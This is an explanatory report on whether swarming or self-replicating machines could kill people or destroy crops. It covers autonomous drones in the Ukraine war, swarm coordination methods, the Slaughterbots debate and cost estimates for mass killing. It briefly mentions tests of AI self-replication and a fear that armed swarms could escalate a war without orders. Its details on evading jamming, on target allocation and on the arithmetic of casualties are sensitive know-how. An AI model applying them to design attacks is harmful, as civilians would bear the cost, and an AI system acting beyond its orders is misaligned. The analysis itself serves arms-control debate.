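# Swarming and self-replicating machines as threats to people and crops: what is feasible and what could control them

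## What machines are meant, and where does the fear come from?

Swarming machines are robots that work in large numbers and coordinate on a shared task. Self-replicating machines are robots, or groups of robots, that make working copies of themselves. Writers, engineers and arms-control campaigners have worried for decades that either kind could kill people on a large scale, directly or by destroying their food. The two technologies are at very different stages. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) cites growing reports that weapons that pick their own targets are already on the battlefield, although, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), it is often unclear from public information how much people took part in a given attack. No one had built a large self-replicating machine when *Past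 Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) surveyed the history of the idea.

### Autonomous weapons, swarms and copies

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so whoever switches it on may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. Anews stresses that the label depends on what the weapon does, whatever it looks like. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot picks every target from a screen, but a device with a sensor and a fixed description of its target can be one, even without any artificial intelligence (AI) on board.

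States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from that December, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand, or if its users attack objects with it and kill nobody. The description would therefore cover a machine that strips wheat fields, provided that the part that does the stripping qualifies as a weapon.

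The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) backed the definition that later appeared in a July 2026 draft. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also treats weapons aimed at people as a separate class and asks for a ban on any triggered by a person's presence or proximity. That ban would cover machines that hunt people but not machines that destroy crops. The ICRC would address crop-destroying machines through another rule, which limits the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

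People use "swarm" loosely for any large number of drones. In the stricter sense, the machines coordinate, so that when one finds something or is lost, the others change what they do. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, the risk researcher Alexey Turchin applies the word to 31 homemade drones, costing roughly $200 each, that attacked a Russian base in Syria. If each drone only flew its own preset route, the attack was a salvo and doesn't meet the stricter definition.

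Self-replication means that a physical machine, or a set of machines, makes a working copy of itself. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, sort such systems by what else they can do. A standard replicator only copies itself. An evolvable replicator can also change through natural selection. A manufacturing replicator also makes other products, so it would interest anyone who wanted a great many drones, since the factory could copy itself and build drones that don't replicate.

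AI researchers also use the term "self-replication" for software that copies itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an AI agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself on other computers without human supervision. The replica consists of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its application code and the software it runs on. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) opens with the mathematician John von Neumann's question of whether a machine can self-replicate, then moves to tests of language models. Evidence that AI software can copy itself is not evidence that robots can, because software copies itself onto existing computers, while a copied drone needs new motors, a new battery and new chips.

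### Three separate threats

A state could order its factories to build hunter-killers, which are mobile machines made only to find and kill people. It could also order robotic locusts, which are small, so far hypothetical machines made only to destroy crops and used in large numbers. The remaining threat is machines that multiply in the field, using material and energy from their surroundings to make more machines. At the extreme, they would consume living matter to do this, a process called ecophagy or, popularly, "grey goo".

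Self-replication is necessary only for machines that are meant to multiply in the field. Hunter-killer machines don't need it, and factory-built robotic locusts would ruin a field just as thoroughly as self-replicating ones. Self-replication could still speed up the production of ordinary drones, if factories used machines that build more factory equipment, but drones can be produced without it.

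Builders have a reason to leave out self-replication. Freitas and Merkle (2004) argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that medical devices made in a controlled factory would be simpler, smaller and more efficient than devices that did the same job and also copied themselves, and they extend the point to other products. Equipment for copying adds weight and more parts that can break. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) likewise argues that fully autonomous replicators are unlikely to be the most efficient way to manufacture goods, and that a central computer guiding production would probably be safer and cheaper.

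Destroying the factory that builds hunter-killers ends their supply, but machines that build copies of themselves don't need a separate factory, so they would remain a worry even if they worked rather badly.

### What each threat would require

A catastrophe would require all of five abilities: making the machines in bulk, powering them, coordinating them, doing the damage, and keeping enough of them working despite breakdowns and defences. How difficult each of these is depends on the threat.

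| Ability | Factory-made hunter-killers | Factory-made robotic locusts | Machines that multiply in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making them in bulk | Factories, chips and a supply chain | The same, with numbers that depend on how much land each machine can cover | A factory for the first set only; after that, the machines must make every part or find it |
| Powering them | Energy to travel and search | Energy to work across whole fields while the crop stands | Energy from the surroundings, for building as well as moving |
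| Coordinating them | Valuable, since people move and hide and uncoordinated machines would search the same ground twice | Less important, since a field stays where it is | Not needed for copying itself |
| Doing the damage | Telling people from everything else, then killing them | Destroying plants over very large areas | Possibly no separate ability, if the copying itself uses up what people or crops need |
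| Surviving breakdowns and defences | Replacements from the factory | Replacements from the factory, before the season ends | Copies must appear faster than machines fail or people destroy them |

The abilities also depend on one another, as a rough cost estimate by Turchin illustrates. He assumes one machine for each of ten billion people, somewhat more than the world's population, at $30 each, about the price of a cheap camera drone in 2018. The total is $300 billion. He estimates that a superpower would pay at most $100 billion, so the price per machine would have to fall to $10, which he thinks mass production could achieve.

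But this calculation assumes that every machine finds a victim and that getting it there costs nothing. Paying for the machines may be easier than getting them to their victims and keeping them working. According to the same account, a small drone's battery lasts around ten minutes, enough for one or two kilometres. A machine that had to travel or wait would need to keep working for days or even years, including in bad weather. Turchin notes that phones can run for years if someone keeps charging them, but they lack the mechanical parts that make a drone fragile.

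He then restates the objections to his scenario as four conditions. Drones would have to cost less than a dollar. Defences would have to lag behind attack. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can do, would have to arrive late relative to narrower AI and to manufacturing. And the great powers would have to want swarms as strategic weapons able to kill civilians. This last condition depends on policy, so it can't be predicted from drone prices.

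Different kinds of catastrophe would require different amounts of each ability. Mass casualties, meaning thousands of deaths or more, would require enough working machines to reach that many people, and the death toll would rise roughly with the number of machines. To cause famine, machines would have to ruin more of the harvest than stocks, imports and replanting could replace.

Extinction is a far higher threshold than mass killing, because even a small group of survivors could prevent it. A weapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive. Convincing evidence that drones could kill a hundred thousand people would therefore be very weak evidence that they could kill everyone. Turchin concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a new world war.

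### Where the fear comes from

The fear of machines that reproduce is older than the computer. Taylor and Dorin trace it to industrial Britain, where Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844) wrote of the mystery of machines making machines. In 1863 Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machinery in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He noted that machines still relied on people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, but thought they might one day do without that help, by means his contemporaries could hardly imagine.

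In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", the robots rise against their makers but cannot make more of themselves without a secret formula that the humans hold. Among the early writers whom Taylor and Dorin review, only Čapek gives much attention to the idea that people might control how machines reproduce. Engineers later proposed a similar safeguard, the broadcast architecture, in which machines do not store a full set of instructions and can copy themselves only while receiving instructions from outside.

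Von Neumann made self-replicating machines a scientific subject in the late 1940s. His *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, published in 1966 after his death, described in the abstract how an automaton could build a copy of itself. Theory has stayed well ahead of practice since then. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) notes that self-replicating machines have been formally proved possible, but that building one has turned out to be more difficult. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) presented a design of 19 small machines, each with a single task, and described it as still a theoretical model.

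Writers imagined self-replicating machines before engineers could build them. In Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953), one side in a long war designs robots that kill, repair themselves and make more of their kind, until they are too dangerous for their designers to approach. In his "Autofac" (1955), the danger is production itself. A network of automatic factories keeps making goods and using up minerals after a war has ended, because the survivors cannot tell it the war is over. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, a character explains that each factory keeps to its own district but the network as a whole has no limit.

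In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), the crew of a powerful spaceship meets clouds of tiny, individually weak machines that are overwhelming together. The threat comes from their coordination as much as from their numbers. Turchin counts the book among the fiction that anticipated a catastrophe caused by small drones.

According to Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson was perhaps one of the first scientists to voice the concern. In a 1972 lecture, he imagined a single "egg machine" whose progeny would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens. He expected people to stay in control of the programs and hoped that such machines would solve humanity's purely economic problems. But he also warned that the technology, if used unwisely, offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

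Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) moved the idea to the scale of molecules. The book described a danger from replicators that could use the natural world as raw material, and Freitas and Merkle credit it with the first discussion of safeguards against them. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to general readers in a magazine essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology shared a danger that earlier weapons did not pose, because their products might copy themselves.

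The drones in the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) do not copy themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, made the film as a fictional warning about small drones that identify particular people and kill them. By the time Turchin wrote about it, the film had drawn several million views and a public dispute over whether its scenario was realistic. The scenario could come true without a breakthrough in self-replication, but it would require cheap drones that can find a person without an operator. Engineers have been working on the parts of that problem for years.

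## Can drones hunt people in swarms without an operator?

A single drone can already do most of what hunting a person without an operator requires. Attack drones in Ukraine fly without satellite navigation, recognise vehicles and people on camera and steer themselves into a target, and at least one Russian model probably chooses its own targets. Swarms are far less advanced. The best-documented swarm in combat had three drones, and a person used one of them to find the target.

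Hunting people in a swarm involves five tasks: navigating to an area, detecting what is there, identifying it, deciding to attack, and coordinating with the other drones. A drone may do one of these well and another not at all, so readers can infer little from the label "AI drone" about how much a person still does.

### Why jamming pushes designers towards autonomy

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, usually over a radio link. The enemy can jam that link with radio noise, and the pilot then loses control. In Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served six months with a Ukrainian FPV team, calls standard models "highly susceptible" to jamming, though he admits that he ended his service a bit disillusioned. Shekhovtsov, in *Russia's War, Artificial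 Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, says jamming is the main reason for new drone designs on both sides.

Pilots can get round jamming by controlling a drone through an optical fibre that it unspools as it flies. This works for up to 40 kilometres, according to Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. But long cables add weight and limit endurance, as Bondar (2026) points out in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

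The other way is to let the drone finish the flight alone, which engineers call terminal guidance. The operator picks a target while the radio link still works. A small onboard computer then follows the target on camera and steers the drone until it hits, so jamming the link during the final approach no longer stops the attack.

Terminal guidance makes drones much more accurate, though estimates of the improvement differ, mainly because they disagree about how often unguided drones hit. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and found that guidance raised FPV hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Kirichenko (2025) reports a rise from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. Without guidance, a unit would use five to ten drones for each hit on the CSIS figures,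 or two to three on Kirichenko's. With guidance, it would use fewer than two on either estimate.

Staffing is another reason to automate. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it flies a pre-programmed path. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, also says in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that machines can decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours and sometimes days. He argues that a country that refuses to let machines decide will therefore lose to one that lets them. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells such systems, but generals on either side could reason the same way.

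Even so, drones with these functions remain a minority. In 2024 the Ukrainian armed forces bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of that year's production. The Institute for the Study of War once judged that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By April 2026, however, Bondar had found basic AI functions on every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe still says that drones with such functions are a small percentage of the millions the two armies have used.

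### Navigating, detecting and identifying

A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence believes the V2U, a Russian attack drone, navigates this way, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

Ukraine uses automatic navigation for groups of cargo drones. An operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. They take off one after another and fly there without GPS, and the operator steers each by hand only in the final minutes. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the system doubled one battalion's deliveries within a month. The drones still seem to depend on a link that an enemy could try to break, because the ministry attributes their ability to stay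 on course to secure communications, even though it calls them invulnerable to electronic warfare.

CSIS put the average range of automatic target recognition in combat at one kilometre, up from 300 metres, with two kilometres possible in the best conditions. The software can pick out tanks, artillery, vehicles and infantry. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russia's military rates its visual and audio processing highly, between 6 and 9 on a nine-step scale of technological readiness, but its language processing only between 1 and 3. These are self-assessments, but they fit what Ukrainian investigators have found in wreckage.

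A drone can follow an object without identifying it. Once an operator has locked a Molniya drone onto a target, its computer tracks the target as a moving object that stands out from the background. Bondar stresses that the software does not classify the object as an armoured vehicle or anything else. She says this is because simple tracking needs less computing power and fails less often.

Other drones sort what they see into classes. Developers train the software on thousands of images until it can recognise a broad category such as "military truck" or "person". The category "person" includes soldiers of both armies, medics, farmers and children, so a drone that recognises it can find people but cannot tell whose side they are on.

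Picking out one particular person is harder still. The best-known military system for choosing individuals is Lavender, a data system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. It chose human targets from patterns in their behaviour rather than from a drone's camera, with little human oversight, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call cited in Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* A drone that hunted the people on such a list would still have to recognise each of them when it arrived.

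### Who picks the target?

In most well-documented cases, a person chooses the target. An NPR reporter watched The Fourth Law test its Lupynis drone, which dozens of Ukrainian units already use. The drone's computer takes over for the last 500 metres of a flight. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. The test showed that the drone could steer towards a target the pilot had chosen, in an open field with nobody shooting at it.

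Terminal guidance has also worked in combat. In November 2025 a Ukrainian FPV drone struck what was probably a Russian tank after losing contact with its operator, who had already picked the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise describes partial autonomy, with people still overseeing decisions to attack. According to The Decoder, CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the Ukrainian battlefield. That finding came from Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, and the evidence about Russian drones suggests that some are fully autonomous.

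In July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Russian operators chose the petrol station as the target area, and software on the drone picked the exact point to hit, although headlines credited the machine with the whole attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage, with object-recognition code they could still read. The draft definition in the CCW talks would probably still cover this drone.

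Investigators also noticed that drones recovered in the region had no communication antennas. The same month, a Molniya with no control antenna hit a site elsewhere in Ukraine, according to BlackSeaNews' *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (2026). A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering by radio, but it doesn't prove that the drone chose its target, since a drone can fly blindly to coordinates that somebody entered before launch. The recognition software in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage strengthens the case that the drone chose its target.

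The V2U is the best candidate for a fully autonomous drone in regular use. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" one. She bases this on V2Us having selected targets independently in the field, and on Ukrainian specialists' examination of captured drones, which found none of the parts an operator would need to control them but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition and decision software. McAuliffe dates the drone's first use to early 2025 and the versions without external communications to late 2025. Much of this evidence comes from one side in the war, though findings from captured hardware are harder to exaggerate than press statements.

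Ukraine claims to have a similar weapon. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said in July 2026 that a drone with no radio link to a pilot had chosen its own targets in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. He did not say when the strikes took place, and added that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Salon also describes an earlier case near Bakhmut in which supposedly autonomous quadcopters killed Russian soldiers. Later reports suggested that users had programmed the quadcopters beforehand, so the drones may not have chosen their own targets.

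There is only thin evidence for the common claim that an autonomous weapon first attacked people in Libya. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. In 2021 a UN panel of experts listed it among the weapons used against retreating forces in 2020. The panel described such weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not show that any Kargu-2 had attacked in that mode or killed anybody. Undark writes only that a drone "may have" directed itself at militia fighters, and notes that it is difficult to prove no human took part.

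Manufacturers' claims need the same caution. The Russian company ZALA Aero said its Lancet drone had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, apparently with AI guiding the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

Shortly before the second Trump administration took office, Undark reported that the United States did not use fully autonomous weapons but was already funding technology that could be used in them. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to deploy thousands of cheap uncrewed vehicles by August 2025. The American company Fortem makes a drone that, once a person has authorised the hunt, chases other drones and catches them in a net without a pilot. Fortem's co-founder said that every customer wanted a human involved.

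Choussat expects the United States and China to acquire fully autonomous drones first, because they have precision manufacturing and the most advanced AI. Russia's V2U drone is evidence against this prediction. It runs on a commercial Nvidia computer and uses Chinese motors and batteries, and Russia is not a leader in AI research.

Official rules leave open how much control people will keep. Ukraine's defence ministry requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. Russian officials also speak of human control, but they mean being able to alter a system, switch it off or limit the types of target it can attack. They don't insist that a person check each target before a strike.

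### Telling friend from enemy

Apart from law and ethics, armies have a practical reason to keep people involved, because targets are hard to identify on a battlefield. Choussat lists camouflage, decoys and the presence of one's own troops as difficulties, and argues that only humans can yet tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy. CSIS reports that designers train their software to spot decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, so machines may be better than people at parts of this task. But recognising a fake tank is easier than recognising a soldier who is trying to surrender, because surrender depends on what the person is doing and why.

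It is still unclear whether a weapon could reliably tell civilians from combatants, according to Undark. The philosopher Erich Riesen argues that machines have an advantage here because a frightened soldier may shoot first, while an army can program a robot to hold fire and risk losing the robot. This would help only if the robot could recognise doubtful cases and its owners wanted it to hold fire.

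Alex Fink, US chief executive of Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company that sells drone swarms, is also cautious. He told AFP that nobody can yet trust the technology to decide "what's a valid target" (*Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*). His admission carries some weight because he has a commercial interest in making his product sound capable.

A weapon whose owner doesn't care whom it kills doesn't have to recognize a uniform, a flag or a gesture of surrender. Landmines have worked this way since the nineteenth century, going off under whoever steps on them. Choussat argues that drones for indiscriminate killing therefore need much less autonomy than battlefield drones, and that ethics and military priorities are bigger obstacles to them than engineering.

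His first claim is sound. Recognising that an object is a person is an ordinary task for computer vision, and the Molniya can follow a moving object without classifying it. His second claim goes beyond the evidence, because in his article he argues about what builders could combine and does not report a working weapon. A machine doesn't gain range or endurance by attacking people indiscriminately, and it must still avoid wasting itself on statues, animals and parked cars.

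This result weakens the hope that poor recognition will keep autonomous weapons off the market. Poor recognition would delay armies that try to obey the law of war more than it would delay a group that wanted to kill civilians.

### How machines coordinate

Each starling in a flock responds to the birds near it, and the flock's movement results from those responses, without a leader or a plan. Engineers can copy this by giving drones local rules, such as keeping a minimum distance from neighbours, matching their direction and staying close to the group. These rules are good at preventing collisions and holding a group together, but they don't determine which drone should attack which target.

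To do that, a swarm needs task allocation, a way to assign targets to its members. The simplest kind is a queue. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, can be fired in salvoes in which the first missile takes the most important target, the second takes the next, and so on. The V2U apparently uses a queue too, with wings in different colours to mark each drone's place. If the second drone detects that the first has missed, it takes over that target.

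According to The Straits Times, the weakness of this arrangement is that a drone that loses sight of the one in front may jump the queue and take the drones behind it along. The V2U still narrowly meets the stricter definition of a swarm, because one drone changes its behaviour when another fails.

More ambitious designs use a shared map. Each machine transmits its position, findings and next action, and adds the others' data to its own map. The group can then divide up the ground and reassign the work of a lost machine. Klare's *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?* quotes a 2014 report in which the defence analyst Paul Scharre imagined machines that would vote on how to attack.

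Sharing everything becomes harder as the swarm grows. A group of *n* machines contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten machines make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500. Radio helps because one broadcast can reach many listeners, but each machine still has to process reports from all the others, and they all have to share the same airtime.

Designers can avoid this by letting each machine exchange data only with, say, its six nearest neighbours, so the load on each machine stays the same as the swarm grows. But data then takes longer to cross the swarm, because it has to pass from neighbour to neighbour. Machines on the far side may act on an outdated map and send two drones after one target.

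A lone drone can avoid jamming by operating without radio, but most swarms need radio to coordinate. The V2U's coloured wings get around this problem because a jammer can't stop other drones from seeing them. But drones can signal only simple information with colour, such as their place in a queue, and not that a search of the next street found nobody.

Klare worries that swarms will communicate too well. Interactions among simple machines can produce group behaviour that nobody programmed, called emergent behaviour, and he fears that armed swarms could invent tactics or escalate a war without orders. Systems fielded so far give little support to this fear, because drones that follow a queue or an operator's list of targets have little room to invent tactics. Shared mistakes are a more immediate danger. The CSIS analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Undark that if one drone in a thousand is prone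 to a particular error, the other 999 could be too.

### How large have swarms become?

Light shows can fly thousands of drones together, but they are poor evidence for swarming because designers plan every drone's path in advance on a central computer. Each drone follows its own path and would fly into an unexpected obstacle.

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China sent ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without satellite positioning or an outside computer. Each drone detected obstacles with its own camera and broadcast its planned path so that the others could keep clear. The swarm was far smaller than those in light shows, but these drones planned their own paths as they flew. They were not looking for people, and nobody was trying to jam them or shoot them down.

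Combat swarms have been about as small. Israel's military used what The Straits Times calls the first combat drone swarm in Gaza in 2021 to track down groups firing rockets, although it is unclear how the drones communicated. In Swarmer's first reported success, in September 2025, a single operator found a target with one scout drone, and the swarm's two bombers attacked it automatically. Fink dates the company's first combat use of early swarm technology to April 2024. The company says it has since tested groups of up to 25.

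Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, lets FPV drones find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator assigns them targets. A National Guard operator told The Straits Times that it had helped to stop massed Russian assaults that moved too fast for individual drones to stop. In all these Ukrainian examples, the machines share the flying, but people still do at least part of the targeting. The cargo drones that Ukraine's defence ministry described in November 2026 coordinate even less. One program plans all their routes, so they work more like drones in a light show than like those in the bamboo forest.

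Russia's most ambitious swarm seems to be only a concept. From 2021 the company Kronshtadt advertised a large combat drone that would direct up to ten small ones, which could swap tasks and replace a lost leader in flight. Bondar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed it, and the Ukrainian soldiers CSIS consulted had not seen such swarms. Because Russia readily tries out unfinished weapons in combat, she takes their absence as a strong sign that the idea was never developed further.

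Ukrainian officials hope for much larger numbers. In May 2026 Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief, told AFP that mass deployment was possible in the coming years, while Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, described swarms as still "in the testing phase". Some progress may be secret, as Tsvok hinted, but a swarm of hundreds would be hard to hide once an army used it.

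Azhnyuk thinks swarms are "totally overhyped". His company is working on full autonomy for individual drones, in a form it can mass-produce. McAuliffe considers a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within the next few years, and they wouldn't have to form a swarm. Uncoordinated drones would waste effort, but an attacker with enough cheap ones could accept that.

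## How many people could a swarm kill, and what would stop it?

A swarm of autonomous drones could probably kill thousands of people if enough of them reached a crowded place without defences. The number of machines needed to kill everyone, their weight and the distances they would have to cover go far beyond any weapons programme so far. Nobody has yet documented a swarm attack on civilians, so estimates rest on arithmetic and on evidence from the war in Ukraine, where people still pilot most small drones.

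### Do swarms count as weapons of mass destruction?

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, Kallenborn (2020) makes the fullest case that some drone swarms are. He finds three reasons why governments treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a special class. Such weapons do far more harm than others, their users can't reliably spare civilians, and they injure by unusual means such as disease or radiation.

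Kallenborn argues that swarms meet the test of harm because an owner can pass any threshold of deaths by adding drones. They fail the test of unusual means because they carry ordinary weapons. Whether they can spare civilians depends on who picks the targets. He sees a swarm as morally no different from a long-range missile if people pick them. Drones that pick their own targets will hit civilians, because software can't yet distinguish a rifle from a rake in bad light, or a soldier from a farmer with a gun. He therefore applies the label only to armed swarms that both move and choose targets by themselves.

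His argument about harm is too broad as it stands, because ten thousand crewed bombers or enough rifles would also pass any threshold. Autonomy matters because it cuts the number of people an attacker needs. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) says the main strategic effect of autonomous weapons lies in their scalability, meaning that an owner can increase their impact just by having more of them. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind the film *Slaughterbots*, explained the idea to Kallenborn in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) by comparing it to Google, which answers billions of queries a day by buying computers, not by hiring billions of people. An army could likewise kill more people by buying more weapons instead of recruiting more soldiers.

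Swarms of piloted drones can't grow in this way because each drone needs its own operator. Kallenborn considers that unworkable for a swarm of tens of thousands. He cites a 2017 RAND Corporation study in which about a third of the US Air Force drone operators in a focus group showed signs of burnout.

Even if drones need no pilots, their range limits how many people a swarm released from one point can kill, however many drones it has. The small battery drone Turchin describes flies one or two kilometres. A circle with a radius of two kilometres covers 12.6 square kilometres, which would hold about 63,000 people in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre. In his conversation with Kallenborn, Russell gave the example of a couple of hundred thousand drones wiping out a city. If each drone can kill one person, 200,000 drones could wipe out a city of at most 200,000 people, and only if every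 drone succeeded.

Kallenborn thinks coordination software is the main limit on a swarm's size. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he cites Intel's drone light shows as a sign of fast progress, because they grew from 100 drones flying at once in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. The shows are weak evidence of coordination, but they do demonstrate that one operator can launch thousands of machines.

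The argument about civilians may not hold in future. Kallenborn accepts that software could improve, and that armies can already reduce the danger by using autonomous weapons at sea or on a closed frontier. A swarm that could recognise civilians would no longer fit his category, however many people it could kill, yet its owner could still order it to attack civilians. Russell similarly points out that being able to build a careful system doesn't prevent engineers from building a careless one.

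Using more drones also leads to more mistakes. If 10,000 drones each attacked once and one attack in a hundred was an error, they would make 100 wrongful attacks. Kallenborn warns that the total could be far higher in a true swarm, because a drone that misidentifies something may pass its mistake on to all the others.

Yet Kallenborn also concludes that swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent, a weapon that prevents an attack because the enemy fears retaliation. The enemy has to believe that the weapon will work. People have few defences against a nuclear strike, but he cites a count of 537 systems on the market for stopping aerial drones. Swarms also depend on batteries and the weather. A nuclear power would gain little by relying on drones instead.

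Civilians, however, own no such systems. Kallenborn rates swarms as highly effective against unprotected crowds and fears that some governments would want them for genocide. He also admits that there is no real case from which to judge the harm. The nearest he found was the attack on Russian forces in Syria in January 2018, and its basic facts are in doubt. His study puts the number of drones at 13, his article at ten, and Turchin at 31. Russia said it had stopped them all without injuries, while a rebel group claimed to have destroyed a missile launcher worth $400 million, which Kallenborn could not confirm.

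### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Weeks after the film came out, Paul Scharre attacked it in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where he works. He thought the film was effective propaganda for a ban on autonomous weapons but a very poor argument for one.

Scharre did not deny that engineers could build such drones. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), itself hostile to the film, quotes the four assumptions he rejected: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would have an effective defence, that governments would fail to keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He called these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful", and added that something as simple as chicken wire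 could defeat the drones in the film. But he conceded that governments could no longer stop a terrorist from turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon.

Russell and three co-authors, including the physicist Max Tegmark, answered Scharre in an article that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) excerpts at length. They pointed out that factories were already mass-producing small drones for use against soldiers, and that buyers could turn these on civilians. Production since then supports their point, with Ukraine alone making roughly two million drones in 2024. However, Scharre's narrower assumption concerned governments that build tiny drones to kill civilians in large numbers, and no government has announced such a programme.

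A sceptic replying to the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* wrote that, three years after the film, nobody seemed to be developing drones like those in the film in public. To him, this suggested that they were neither easy to build nor very useful. His argument has weakened since Russia fielded the V2U, although the V2U is a battlefield weapon and much larger than the film's drones.

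Russell and his co-authors expected autonomous drones to cost less than an AK-47 rifle, and argued that terrorists could therefore afford many of them. The Islamic State group (ISIS) had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, probably enough for millions of drones if a black market offered them. But ISIS also had to pay fighters and run territory. According to Kallenborn, it carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul, or three to four a day, far fewer than thousands at once.

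Autonomy replaces the pilot, but people still have to store, charge and check the drones. If that took ten minutes per drone, 10,000 drones would need almost 1,700 hours of work, or a week's labour from about 40 people. A state could easily supply that labour, but a terrorist cell would find it difficult to hide.

The two sides disagreed most about whether defences would arrive in time. Russell and his co-authors cited the German bombing of British cities in the Second World War, when Britain had the strongest of reasons to find a defence. They wrote that after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective, less effective than at the start.

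The comparison is fair as a warning about the first months of a new kind of attack, but less useful as a forecast for a long war. Russia launched 656 long-range drones at Ukraine on the night of 1–2 June 2026, and 33 of them hit something, according to Ukrainian figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026), so about 95 per cent failed. These figures come from the defenders, and the drones were far bigger and easier to detect than those in the film, but they don't fit the idea that attackers always stay ahead.

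### What would it cost to kill everyone?

Turchin's estimate of $300 billion, at $30 per person, holds only if every drone kills somebody. One can relax that assumption with a simple formula:

cost = *N* × *p* ÷ *s*

Here *N* is the number of people, *p* is the price of a drone and *s* is the share of drones that kill someone. Turchin sets *s* at 1. If only one drone in ten kills someone, *s* is 0.1, and the cost is ten times as high.

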